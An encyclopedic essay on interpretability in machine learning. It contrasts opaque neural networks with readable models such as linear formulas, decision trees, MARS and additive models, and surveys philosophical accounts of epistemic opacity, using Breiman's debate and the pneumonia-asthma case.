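# Black-box neural networks and transparent simple models in the philosophy of machine learning

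## What there is to understand in a trained model

A machine-learning model is a black box when people cannot grasp how its outputs depend on its inputs, or when its owner does not let them look inside. Deep neural networks, the models behind image recognition and chatbots, are the usual example. Simpler models are called transparent with little argument, such as a formula with a few terms or a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction. Philosophers of science have written a good deal about why networks are opaque and what could be done about it but, as Tim Räz noted in *ML Interpretability* (2022), they have mostly left the simple models alone. It is hard to say what a network lacks without first explaining what makes a linear formula transparent, which is less obvious than it seems.

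### From data to a function

The debate mostly concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The dataset is a list of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). For flats in a city, xᵢ might hold the floor area and age of flat i, and yᵢ its sale price. The aim is to find a function f whose predictions f(xᵢ) are close to the yᵢ, and which also predicts prices well for flats that are not in the list.

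A modeller first chooses the general form of a function, f, and leaves some of the numbers in it open. These numbers are the parameters. The modeller also chooses a loss function, which measures how bad the predictions are. A common choice is the average of the squared errors, (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², over the dataset. Training is the search for parameter values that make the loss small. Once training ends, the parameters are fixed, and f is an ordinary mathematical function from inputs to outputs, called the predictor function.

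A loss of this sort measures only error, so unless the designer adds a constraint, the search does not favour functions that people can follow. In 2001 Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests (a method that pools the predictions of many decision trees), described two cultures of statistical modelling. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes his contrast between traditional statistics, which aims at "a simple and understandable picture" of how a response depends on the inputs, and algorithmic modelling, which looks for a function that predicts well, whatever it reveals about the variables.

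### Two formulas, both written out in full

Suppose training on the flats gives this, in thousands of euros:

f(area, age) = 50 + 3 · area − 1 · age

The formula values a 20-year-old flat of 60 square metres at 50 + 180 − 20 = 210, in thousands of euros. If the flat sold for 220, the squared error is 100. Each of the formula's three parameters is easy to interpret. Each extra square metre adds 3,000 euros to the predicted price of any flat, and each year of age subtracts 1,000. A reader can also see without testing that the formula fails for some homes, because it values a 10-square-metre room in a 90-year-old building at minus 10,000 euros.

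A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear step, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. With two layers between input and output the whole thing still fits on a line:

f(x) = w₃ · σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here σ is the nonlinear step, W₁, W₂ and w₃ hold the weights, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ hold the constants. If x is a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels and each of the two middle layers has 500 units, the model has 5,251,501 parameters, which is few by current standards. Anyone who has the file can print the parameters on about 10,500 pages, at 500 numbers a page, and can also work out an output by hand. At one multiplication a second, one photograph takes about two months of nonstop work.

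We have the formula for both the simple model and the neural network, but having it gives us much understanding only of the simple model. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) write that scientists may know every parameter of a neural network and still not understand what it does with an input, because so many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to features people recognise in the data.

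In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as any fixed function that, given parameters, turns a measurement into a prediction. Both Newton's law of gravity and a deep network fit this definition. They take it as an axiom that the two differ only in scale, and they compare interpretability with description length, roughly the length of the shortest complete specification of the model. This explains why the one-line formula for the network does not help us understand it, because a complete specification also has to include the five million weights.

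But size is not the only thing that affects whether people can understand a model. A short description helps only if people can work out from it how the function behaves. For example, one function takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats this step fifty times. The description is one sentence long and the function has one input, yet nobody can tell by looking at it whether a given x will end up near 0 or near 1.

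### Five objects of understanding

Suppose a hospital uses a network that takes a photograph of a mole and returns a probability of melanoma. A regulator may want to understand the predictor function, or how the output varies over all the photographs the hospital might feed in. An engineer may want to understand the inner computation, including what the units in the middle layers respond to. Answering the regulator's question does not settle the engineer's, since networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes no output. A theorist may ask why training ended at these parameters and why they also work for photographs that were not in the dataset. The patient wants to know about the prediction for her own mole. A dermatologist may care about the network only as a means of learning about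 melanoma.

The dermatologist's interest differs from all the others. The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), distinguish understanding of a model from understanding with a model, which is understanding of the phenomena that the model helps people reason about. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two sorts of agents live on a checkerboard, and any agent who is unhappy with the mix of neighbours moves to a random free square. Even if agents object only to being in a minority of less than a third, the board ends up highly segregated. Someone can understand this model thoroughly, including how the result changes with the size of the neighbourhood or the agents' preferences, without being able to say why Chicago is segregated. The model leaves out income differences and discrimination by lenders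 and estate agents. For Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, understanding of a model is necessary but never sufficient for understanding with it, and modellers easily mistake the first for the second. They wrote about theoretical models that need not be fitted to any data, but they expected the approach to carry over to fitted ones. Whether the necessity claim holds for neural networks was later disputed.

The regulator wants a global understanding of f, covering all its inputs, while the patient wants a local one, covering a single output or how f behaves for photographs very like the patient's. The distinction hardly matters for the flat prices, because an extra square metre has the same effect everywhere, so whoever understands the formula at one point understands it at all of them. In a network, darkening a patch of pixels may raise the output for one photograph and lower it for the next, so the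 regulator may learn very little from even a perfect local account.

Räz calls the degree to which people can grasp the whole predictor function "functional interpretability", and he gives two reasons for putting it first. First, nobody understands a model without knowing what it does, even if there is more to understand than that. Second, what a model does matters to nearly everyone with a stake in it, including people subject to its decisions who will never care about hidden layers. The similar phrase "functional understanding" has a much weaker meaning in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), where it is knowledge of what a thing is supposed to do, without knowledge of how it does it. The hospital's receptionist has functional understanding of the network, while functional interpretability would mean knowing which photographs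 get which outputs.

### Complexity and secrecy

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for data analysts, uses "black box" for models whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand and for proprietary models. Its example of a proprietary model is one from an outside company, which Google used in place of the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index during the 2018 California wildfires.

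These are separate problems, though both go by the name "black box". If an estate agent keeps the three-parameter price formula secret, it is a black box to every buyer, and publishing it would completely solve the problem. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, may be a similar case, secret but possibly simple. Publishing the melanoma network would not solve its problem, because its own engineers can already see every weight and it is still a black box to them. Large language models often have both problems, and the two are easy to confuse. Gambhir and colleagues class common language models as "proprietary black boxes" because users have no access to them. That is true of many, but some developers publish their models' weights, and those models are no easier to understand.

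The remedies for secrecy are mostly legal and commercial. Philosophers have been more interested in complexity, and the unqualified term "black box" usually means a model that is too complicated to understand.

### What counts as grasping a function

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science did not think understanding deserved a theory. Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern debate on scientific explanation, considered it a psychological by-product of having an explanation. This view would be fair if understanding were only the feeling that something makes sense, because that feeling is a poor guide. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski cite experiments in which people overestimated how detailed and coherent their understanding was.

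They propose instead that understanding something is the ability to draw correct what-if inferences about it, such as what would have happened had things been different, or what would have to change to get another result. Understanding then comes in degrees, since people can get more or fewer of these inferences right and be more or less precise about them. It is also public, in that an examiner can find out whether a student understands the flat-price formula by asking what happens to the price if the flat is ten years older, without needing to know how it feels to be the student.

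This test has a loophole when applied to a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the melanoma network can correctly determine what it would output for an altered photograph by running it on that photograph. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski even count the scientist and her model together as the subject that understands, because so much scientific reasoning happens on paper and in computers. Taken literally, this would mean that the user and network together understand f perfectly, and that no function on a working computer could be a black box. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can partly answer this objection, because they hold that understanding a model takes more than solving it for a given case. One must also see how its properties change with its assumptions and judge which parts matter. They warn that people who use simulations built by others can draw inferences fluently with a very shallow understanding.

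A criterion from Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks closes the loophole more directly. As worded in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations. The flat-price formula meets this criterion because one can see at a glance that bigger flats cost more and that age never raises the price. Running the network is an exact calculation, so it does not count, and hardly anyone could say anything about the network's outputs without running it. The criterion is a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may still be intelligible in another way. It is also relative to people's skills. A table of coefficients that a statistician understands at a glance may be only numbers to her neighbour, so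 anyone who calls a model transparent has to specify for whom.

The same review objects that de Regt asks too little of a good explanation, because a just-so story can be intelligible, consistent and in line with the evidence. This is a serious worry for understanding with a model. It matters less for understanding of a model, where the object is f itself, because anyone who claims to know how f behaves can always test the claim by making a prediction and then running f. Räz accordingly uses both criteria, what-if inference and qualitative anticipation, to judge whether people grasp a predictor function, and leaves aside whether f is true to the world.

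Understanding a trained model does not require an explanation in the traditional sense. *Beyond explanation* argues that someone understands a phenomenon by grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it, with or without an explanation of the phenomenon. Beisbart and Räz likewise suggest that interpretability is about objectual understanding, which means understanding a subject matter as a whole and includes answers to why-questions.

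There are broadly two ways to help people understand a trained model better. One is to restrict the model's form before training so that people can understand the result directly, which makes the model inherently interpretable. The other is to train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to explain its behaviour, which gives a post hoc explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), sees a "chasm" between the two. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), argues instead that post hoc interpretability and model transparency are levels of a single type of understanding.

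Who is right depends on why people can grasp some models and what they can still know about a function that nobody can grasp. Philosophers have mostly pursued these two questions separately.

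## Models designed to be read, 1984 to 2015

Statisticians were designing models for people to read long before philosophers took up the opacity of neural networks. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published their method for growing decision trees in 1984. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani invented generalized additive models in the same decade, and Friedman published multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, in 1991. Räz points out that interpretability was one of Friedman's main objectives for MARS, along with accuracy, smoothness and ease of computation. All three methods can fit patterns that a linear formula misses and still produce a result that a person can read.

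In the examples below, each model predicts the price of a flat in thousands of euros. The inputs are now the flat's area in square metres and its distance from the city centre in kilometres. Each formula has its own invented numbers, so the differences between their prices for the same flat are not meaningful.

### The linear model

A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

where β is a constant and each weight w is the change in the output when its input goes up by one. For the flats this might be

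price = 40 + 2 · area − 5 · distance

A flat of 80 square metres, 6 kilometres from the centre, comes to 40 + 160 − 30 = 170.

Fitting such a model is easy. Plotted against the parameters, the average squared error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, unless some inputs duplicate others. Every slope is zero at that point, which gives one linear equation per parameter. For the flats, a computer directly solves three equations with three unknowns.

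The drawback of a linear model is that an input's effect never varies, so an extra square metre adds 2,000 euros to the price of a studio or a mansion. Modellers can add squares and products of the inputs, but they have to work out which ones to add. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes one such attempt from the mid-1970s, when he was a freelance consultant on a US Environmental Protection Agency project to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. The modellers had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They ran large linear regressions, dropped the weaker variables, added squares and products of the rest, and then dropped more. The final formula still produced too many false alarms, and the project failed.

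### The decision tree

Breiman turned to decision trees on another project for the agency, which wanted a computer to identify compounds containing chlorine from their mass spectra. A mass spectrum records the weights of a compound's fragments. A trained chemist can work out the compound's structure from it, but slowly. Spectra differ in length, so they fit badly into a formula with a fixed list of inputs. Breiman drew up 1,500 yes-or-no questions that apply to a spectrum of any length. A tree built from them was 95 per cent accurate, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

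The 1984 method, CART (short for classification and regression trees), selects the questions automatically. Four flats are enough to show how.

| Flat | Area (m²) | Distance (km) | Price (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 9 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 3 | 110 |
| C | 80 | 8 | 190 |
| D | 90 | 2 | 200 |

CART tries every question of the form "is this input at most t?", with t taken from the data. Each question divides the flats into two groups. CART predicts the average price in each group and adds up the squared errors. There are six questions here. Asking whether the area is at most 50 puts A and B together, with an average of 105, and C and D together, with an average of 195. Every prediction is off by 5, so the total is 4 · 25 = 100. Asking whether the distance is at most 3 puts the cheap flat B with the expensive flat D, and the total is 8,100. The other four questions each separate one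 flat from the rest and give about 4,867. CART therefore splits on area at 50, then repeats the search within each group.

If splitting continued until every flat had its own group, the error would be zero, but the tree would predict poorly for other flats. CART first grows a tree that is too large and then prunes it, merging groups where the loss of accuracy is small. The usual method adds a fixed penalty for each final group, or leaf, to the squared error and selects the tree with the lowest total. With a penalty of 60, the total is 0 + 240 = 240 for four leaves, 50 + 180 = 230 for three, 100 + 120 = 220 for two, and 8,260 for a tree with no split, so CART keeps the tree with two leaves.

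With a few hundred flats, the result might be a tree with three leaves. Flats of up to 60 square metres cost 110. Larger ones cost 190 within 5 kilometres of the centre and 150 further out, so the flat of 80 square metres at 6 kilometres costs 150. The same tree as a formula is

price = 110 · I(area ≤ 60) + 190 · I(area > 60 and distance ≤ 5) + 150 · I(area > 60 and distance > 5)

where I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. In this tree, distance makes no difference to small flats and a difference of 40,000 euros to large ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The linear formula above has none. On the other hand, the tree gives a flat of 61 square metres and one of 200 the same price if they are equally far out.

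Decision trees became popular in medicine. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in a textbook that Räz quotes, suggest that this may be because a tree "mimics the way that a doctor thinks".

### MARS

MARS keeps the thresholds of a tree but replaces the jumps with bends. It builds its formulas out of hinge functions. The hinge max(0, x − t) is zero until x reaches a point t, called the knot, and then rises in a straight line. Its mirror image is max(0, t − x). A fitted model might be

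price = 100 + 2 · max(0, area − 60) − 5 · max(0, distance − 5)

which gives 100 + 40 − 5 = 135 for the same flat. Area has no effect up to 60 square metres and adds 2,000 euros per square metre after that. Distance costs nothing for the first 5 kilometres and 5,000 euros for each further one.

Many neural networks also use the hinge, with its knot at zero, as their nonlinear step, but each hinge in MARS takes a single input rather than a weighted sum of inputs.

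The algorithm starts with a constant. At each step it takes every mirrored pair of hinges, with knots at the data points, and multiplies it by each term already in the model. It then adds the pair of products that reduces the error most. Multiplying by the constant gives a plain hinge. Multiplying by an earlier hinge gives an interaction, such as −0.1 · max(0, area − 60) · max(0, distance − 5). If the formula included this term, each kilometre beyond the fifth would lower the price of an 80-square-metre flat by 7,000 euros, but would still lower the price of a 60-square-metre flat by 5,000 euros.

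The modeller decides in advance how many hinges can be multiplied together in a term. With a limit of one, the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate contribution from each input. With a limit of two, a reader can group the terms into functions of one input, which can be plotted as curves, and functions of two inputs, which can be plotted as surfaces.

Growth stops at a preset number of terms, by which time the model usually fits its own data too closely. The algorithm then deletes terms one at a time, always the one whose removal raises the error least, and this leaves a series of models from large to small. It picks one of them by generalized cross-validation, which penalises size:

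GCV = (sum of squared errors) / (1 − M/n)²

Here n is the number of flats, and M is the number of coefficients plus a penalty for each knot. The model with the smallest GCV is chosen. Suppose there are 100 flats and the penalty is two per knot. The formula above has three coefficients and two knots, so M is 7 and the divisor is 0.93², or about 0.86. Adding another hinge with its own knot would raise M to 10 and lower the divisor to 0.81, so the hinge would reduce the GCV only if it cut the squared error by more than about 6 per cent. Räz notes that no theory settles how to weigh extra variables against extra splits, and that modellers choose on pragmatic grounds.

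### The generalized additive model

A generalized additive model allows almost any smooth curve for each input, and in its basic form it rules out interactions:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

For the flats, the model consists of a constant and two curves. The constant might be the average price, 150. The area curve might start at −45 for a flat of 30 square metres, rise steeply through zero at 65, reach +15 at 80 and flatten out near +50 for very large flats. The distance curve might stay close to +20 for the first 3 kilometres, fall to zero at 5 and −5 at 6, and level off around −30 in the outer suburbs. To price the usual flat, a reader looks up 80 square metres on one curve and 6 kilometres on the other, adds both values to the constant and gets 150 + 15 − 5 = 160.

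The standard fitting procedure, backfitting, adjusts one curve at a time, starting with both flat at zero. It subtracts the constant and the current distance curve from every price and fits a smooth curve in area to what remains. Then it subtracts the constant and the new area curve from every price and fits the distance curve to the remainder. It then refits the area curve, because it fitted the first one without a distance curve to subtract. If large flats tend to be in the suburbs, the first area curve understates the value of space, and later rounds correct this. The procedure stops when the curves hardly change from one round to the next.

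Hastie and Tibshirani explained that the form lets an analyst plot each curve separately once the model is fitted, to "examine the roles of the predictors in modelling the response" (quoted by Räz). But because the curves are separate, two of them cannot reproduce the tree above, in which distance matters only for large flats.

The same form works for yes-or-no outcomes such as death. The sum then gives the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the outcome. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is a logistic regression, which Breiman described as a de facto standard for publication in medical journals.

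### Breiman's grades

By 2001 Breiman, who had helped invent one of the most readable methods in statistics, was arguing that statisticians should put accuracy first and try to understand their models afterwards. He estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the traditional culture, which assumes a formula for how nature produced the data and draws conclusions from the fitted parameters. He put the other 2 per cent in the algorithmic culture.

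He objected that conclusions drawn in the traditional way are about the model and not about nature. One of his examples is a regression of academics' salaries on gender and measures of performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear formula suited the data.

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He had once shown judges in Colorado a large tree explaining what delayed criminal trials in the state. One split showed that District N was slow, and on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known those people were dragging their feet. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. A forest consists of 50 or 100 trees, each grown with some randomness in the data and in the choice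 of variables, and predicts by majority vote. On each of ten datasets, the forest made fewer errors than a single tree. The error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent for recognising printed letters and from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent for breast cancer, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent for diabetes.

From such results he concluded that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and called this the Occam dilemma. His table is limited evidence for so general a claim, because it compares forests with single trees, which he rated as middling predictors, and not with MARS or additive models. Rudin and others later disputed that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict.

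Breiman also argued that readable models are less informative than they look. If a statistician wants the best linear formula using five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 candidates, and many may have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. Each gives a different picture of which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The effect also occurs with trees. When he removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error.

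Breiman's best case concerns 155 hepatitis patients with 19 recorded variables. Logistic regression predicted who would die with an error rate of 17.4 per cent, and judging by its coefficients, variables 7 and 11 were the most important. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3 per cent. To find out which variables mattered most to the forest's predictions, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the errors increased. The increase was largest for variables 12 and 17. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone then had an error rate of 15.7 per cent, lower than with all 19. The readable model's coefficients had singled out the wrong variables, and Breiman had found a better one with the help of the unreadable forest.

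In one of the replies printed with the paper, the British statistician David Cox called Breiman's picture of mainstream statistics a caricature, though one with enough truth in it to be thought-provoking. He accepted, somewhat against his inclinations, that a purely empirical black box is sometimes the better choice, and suggested short-term economic forecasting and flood warnings as examples. But he noted that many predictions concern conditions quite different from those in the data, such as how many fewer cancers there would be in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10 per cent. He thought such predictions became increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Ideally, he wanted methods to be transparent and firmly based on a model.

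Bradley Efron of Stanford wrote that Breiman's paper looked, at first and second glance, like an argument against scientific insight and in favour of "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He warned that new methods always seem better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them, and that complicated methods are harder to criticise. He was also unconvinced about the hepatitis data. Variable 12 or 17 had appeared in 60 per cent of the models fitted to resampled data, but variable 19 by itself had appeared in 59 per cent, so it was unclear what "important" meant. He wrote that prediction alone is enough for a post office reading handwritten addresses, but that the ultimate aim of most statistical surveys is to find causes. *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020), a blog on causal inference, credits both men with noticing what Breiman's paper lacked.

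### Pneumonia and asthma

A medical project in the 1990s had already encountered the problem Cox described. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their main dataset covered 14,199 adults, about 11 per cent of whom died. All were inpatients at one of 78 American hospitals, so the data included nobody who had stayed at home.

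Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules. For each model, the researchers counted how many of the patients predicted to survive had died. The models' error rates were within 1 per cent of one another, whether 10 or 60 per cent of patients were put in this group. The models differed more in how many variables and parameters they had, which affected whether a hospital could use them as guidelines on paper.

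Richard Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to it in 2015. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, which he wrote with Lou and others, reports that the neural networks were the most accurate models. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients the network was ahead by only about 0.02. This is compatible with the 1997 result, because the AUC covers all patients and the earlier test covered only those with the best prospects.

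The researchers nevertheless decided that the network was too risky for real patients, and went ahead with logistic regression. The rule learner's output had alarmed them. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) had described the ideal model as one that needs only a few key findings and that a physician could work out on paper. One of its rules classes a patient as high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. Ambrosino and colleagues also penalised the learner more for classing a patient who later died as low risk than for the opposite mistake. When they made the penalty 30 times as large, the rules classed 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of these died, which is the 1 per cent that the clinicians wanted. By the usual measure the model was poor. It classified only 45 per cent of patients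 correctly, because it classed most of the survivors as high risk.

Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the datasets, the program produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

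Ambrosino and colleagues had acknowledged that using a model trained on inpatients to decide who can stay at home requires assuming that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often outside it. This assumption was false for people with asthma.

Caruana and colleagues are certain that the network had learned the same pattern, though they infer this from the rule, not from inspecting the network. They could have retrained it without the asthma patients or removed the asthma input, but they rejected it because they worried about similar patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received more aggressive care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had the asthma error too, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

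They still cared about accuracy. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper and colleagues (2005) thought it important to seek the best possible predictive performance.

### An additive model with pairs

In their 2015 study Caruana and colleagues tried to get the network's accuracy from a model that doctors could read. They used an additive model with a limited number of interactions:

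log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

They fitted the single-input curves first. Then they ranked all 1,035 pairs of the 46 inputs by how well each pair accounted for the remaining errors, and kept the best ten. The resulting model has 56 terms, which doctors can view as 46 graphs and ten heat maps. The team built the curves from many small trees, because smooth curves missed detail and were closer in accuracy to logistic regression. They also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The AUC scores were as follows.

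| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs has the best score for pneumonia and is 0.0002 short of the best for readmission. The table has no row for the 1990s network, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the best additive model. These figures show little of Breiman's conflict between accuracy and simplicity, although the pneumonia scores are too close together to show much of one anyway. Some of the gain over logistic regression came from letting the algorithm shape the curves. Doctors had cut age into ranges such as 18 to 39 and 40 to 54 for the logistic regression, and when the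 team gave the additive model the same ranges for its continuous inputs, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

Each graph gives an amount to add to the log odds. The average patient has a risk of about 10 per cent, or −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which on its own raises the risk to nearly 14 per cent.

The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the team found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database had stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91 per cent of the patients had this value.

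In the model, having cancer raises the risk of death and having asthma lowers it. Both effects are equally real in the data, and nothing in the graphs marks either as misleading. A reader would suspect the asthma effect only if they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and could explain it only if they knew how hospitals treat asthma. When readers have less background knowledge, they may not be able to explain a pattern from the graphs alone. For example, the risk of death jumps at age 67. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether this was related to retirement and changes in health insurance, but they could not rule out overfitting or the influence of another variable. They warned against interpreting the curves as causal, although a model this clear makes it tempting.

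Repairing the model also takes medical judgement. An expert can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the data contain no asthma patients who stayed at home, so they cannot determine how much asthma should raise it. Dropping asthma from the data and retraining is not safe either, because the curves for correlated inputs, perhaps wheezing or chronic lung disease, may change to compensate.

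The readmission model has the same form but 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to go through carefully. To show that it was still intelligible, Caruana and colleagues took three patients and listed the six terms that added most to each one's risk. For one patient these were mostly counts of earlier hospital stays, and for another they were drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. These lists help a doctor understand a given patient's prediction, but they leave most of the model unread.

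## How philosophers came to describe opacity, from 2004

Philosophers worked out what it means for a computation to be opaque by thinking about scientific simulations, before many of them were interested in neural networks. Paul Humphreys of the University of Virginia wrote about "epistemically opaque" processes in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. Later writers applied the idea to neural networks and then distinguished different kinds of opacity, because someone can know a lot about a network in one respect and almost nothing in another.

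### Simulations that nobody can follow

Physicists can solve the equations for a simple pendulum making small swings, which gives them a formula for its position at any moment. If they hang a second pendulum from the first, they can still write down the equations, but they have no such formula. A computer has to take the starting position, work out where both pendulums will be a fraction of a second later, and repeat this thousands of times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, scientists sometimes use step-by-step methods for this reason.

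Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a weaker and a stronger kind of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. A simulation may therefore stop being opaque to a student once she has read the code and checked the steps. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. Most scientific simulations have too many steps for any person or group to check, so Humphreys considered them essentially opaque to humans.

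Which elements are relevant depends on the process and the agent. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include.

Humphreys was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who doubted that simulations raised new philosophical problems. They argued that the equations for a double pendulum relate to the world in the same way as those for a simple one. Humphreys answered that scientists also have to compute a result from the equations, and that no human can follow the computation. If mathematicians found an exact solution, he wrote, the opacity would disappear. For Humphreys, then, the computation is opaque even though a physicist may understand the equations perfectly well.

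### What carries over to neural networks

Beisbart and Räz note that the definition fits neural networks in two ways, because nobody can follow the computations that train a network or those that turn an input into an output. For example, a photograph could take two months to process by hand.

But a simulation usually starts from equations that represent something. In the pendulum program, one variable is the angle of the upper rod and another is its speed, and physicists had reasons to believe the equations they chose. Buijsman and Durán (2024) point out in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that a trained network usually has no such equations and no explicit representation of physical quantities. They make an exception for neuroscience, where the units may stand for real neurons. Beisbart and Räz report that Humphreys later called networks "representationally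 opaque" because they do not represent their subject in a form that people can examine.

Buijsman and Durán describe a case where this may have mattered. Climate scientists trained a network on the output of a detailed physical model to replace a slow part of a climate simulation. The network was very accurate on its test data but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 kelvin warmer than in training. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that it failed because it did not represent the physical processes.

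The lack of a theory cannot fully explain why networks are opaque, though, because the flat-price formula has no theory behind it either. Its weights also come from fitting data, and it also fails for unusual homes. But each of its weights has a plain meaning, so a reader can predict the failure. The climate scientists could not identify their network's limit from its weights in the same way.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

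In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms that affect people's lives, such as those used for credit scoring, spam filtering and web search. A company or state may keep the algorithm secret, the people affected may lack the technical skill to read it, or the opacity may come from the characteristics of machine learning and its scale. She described this last source as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and the way humans reason.

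Burrell adds illiteracy to the contrast between secrecy and complexity. Publishing an algorithm does not cure illiteracy, but education can. The mismatch she describes between a model's calculations and human reasoning also differs slightly from Humphreys's problem of too many steps. Suppose a spam filter adds up weights for 10,000 words, and "the" and "your" count slightly towards spam. Anyone can follow the sum for a short email, but a person would not give that sum as a reason for calling the email a scam. The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the mismatch as a variant of Humphreys's notion and criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself.

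Opacity due to illiteracy is clearly a fact about people, but philosophers disagree about whether other kinds of opacity are too. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers in explainable AI that opacity is an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems, resulting from their complexity. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, argues instead that opacity is always a condition of particular agents, with their own abilities and interests, in relation to a particular process. Even Humphreys's "essential" opacity depends on the nature of the agent. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from agents' limitations.

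The melanoma network is opaque because it has more weights than people can keep track of, so its opacity depends on both the network's size and people's limits.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Humphreys concluded in 2004 that scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), the philosopher Kathleen Creel called this conclusion premature. She set aside opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy and asked what remains opaque to skilled people with full access to a system.

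Creel objected that following the steps is the wrong test. A programmer can inspect a calculation after it has finished, so speed is not the obstacle. Following one input all the way through is not enough either, since that input might immediately produce an error message. She made the same objection to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's notion of a "simulatable" model, one that a person can work through in reasonable time. Even someone who had checked every step might not understand how the steps together produce the result.

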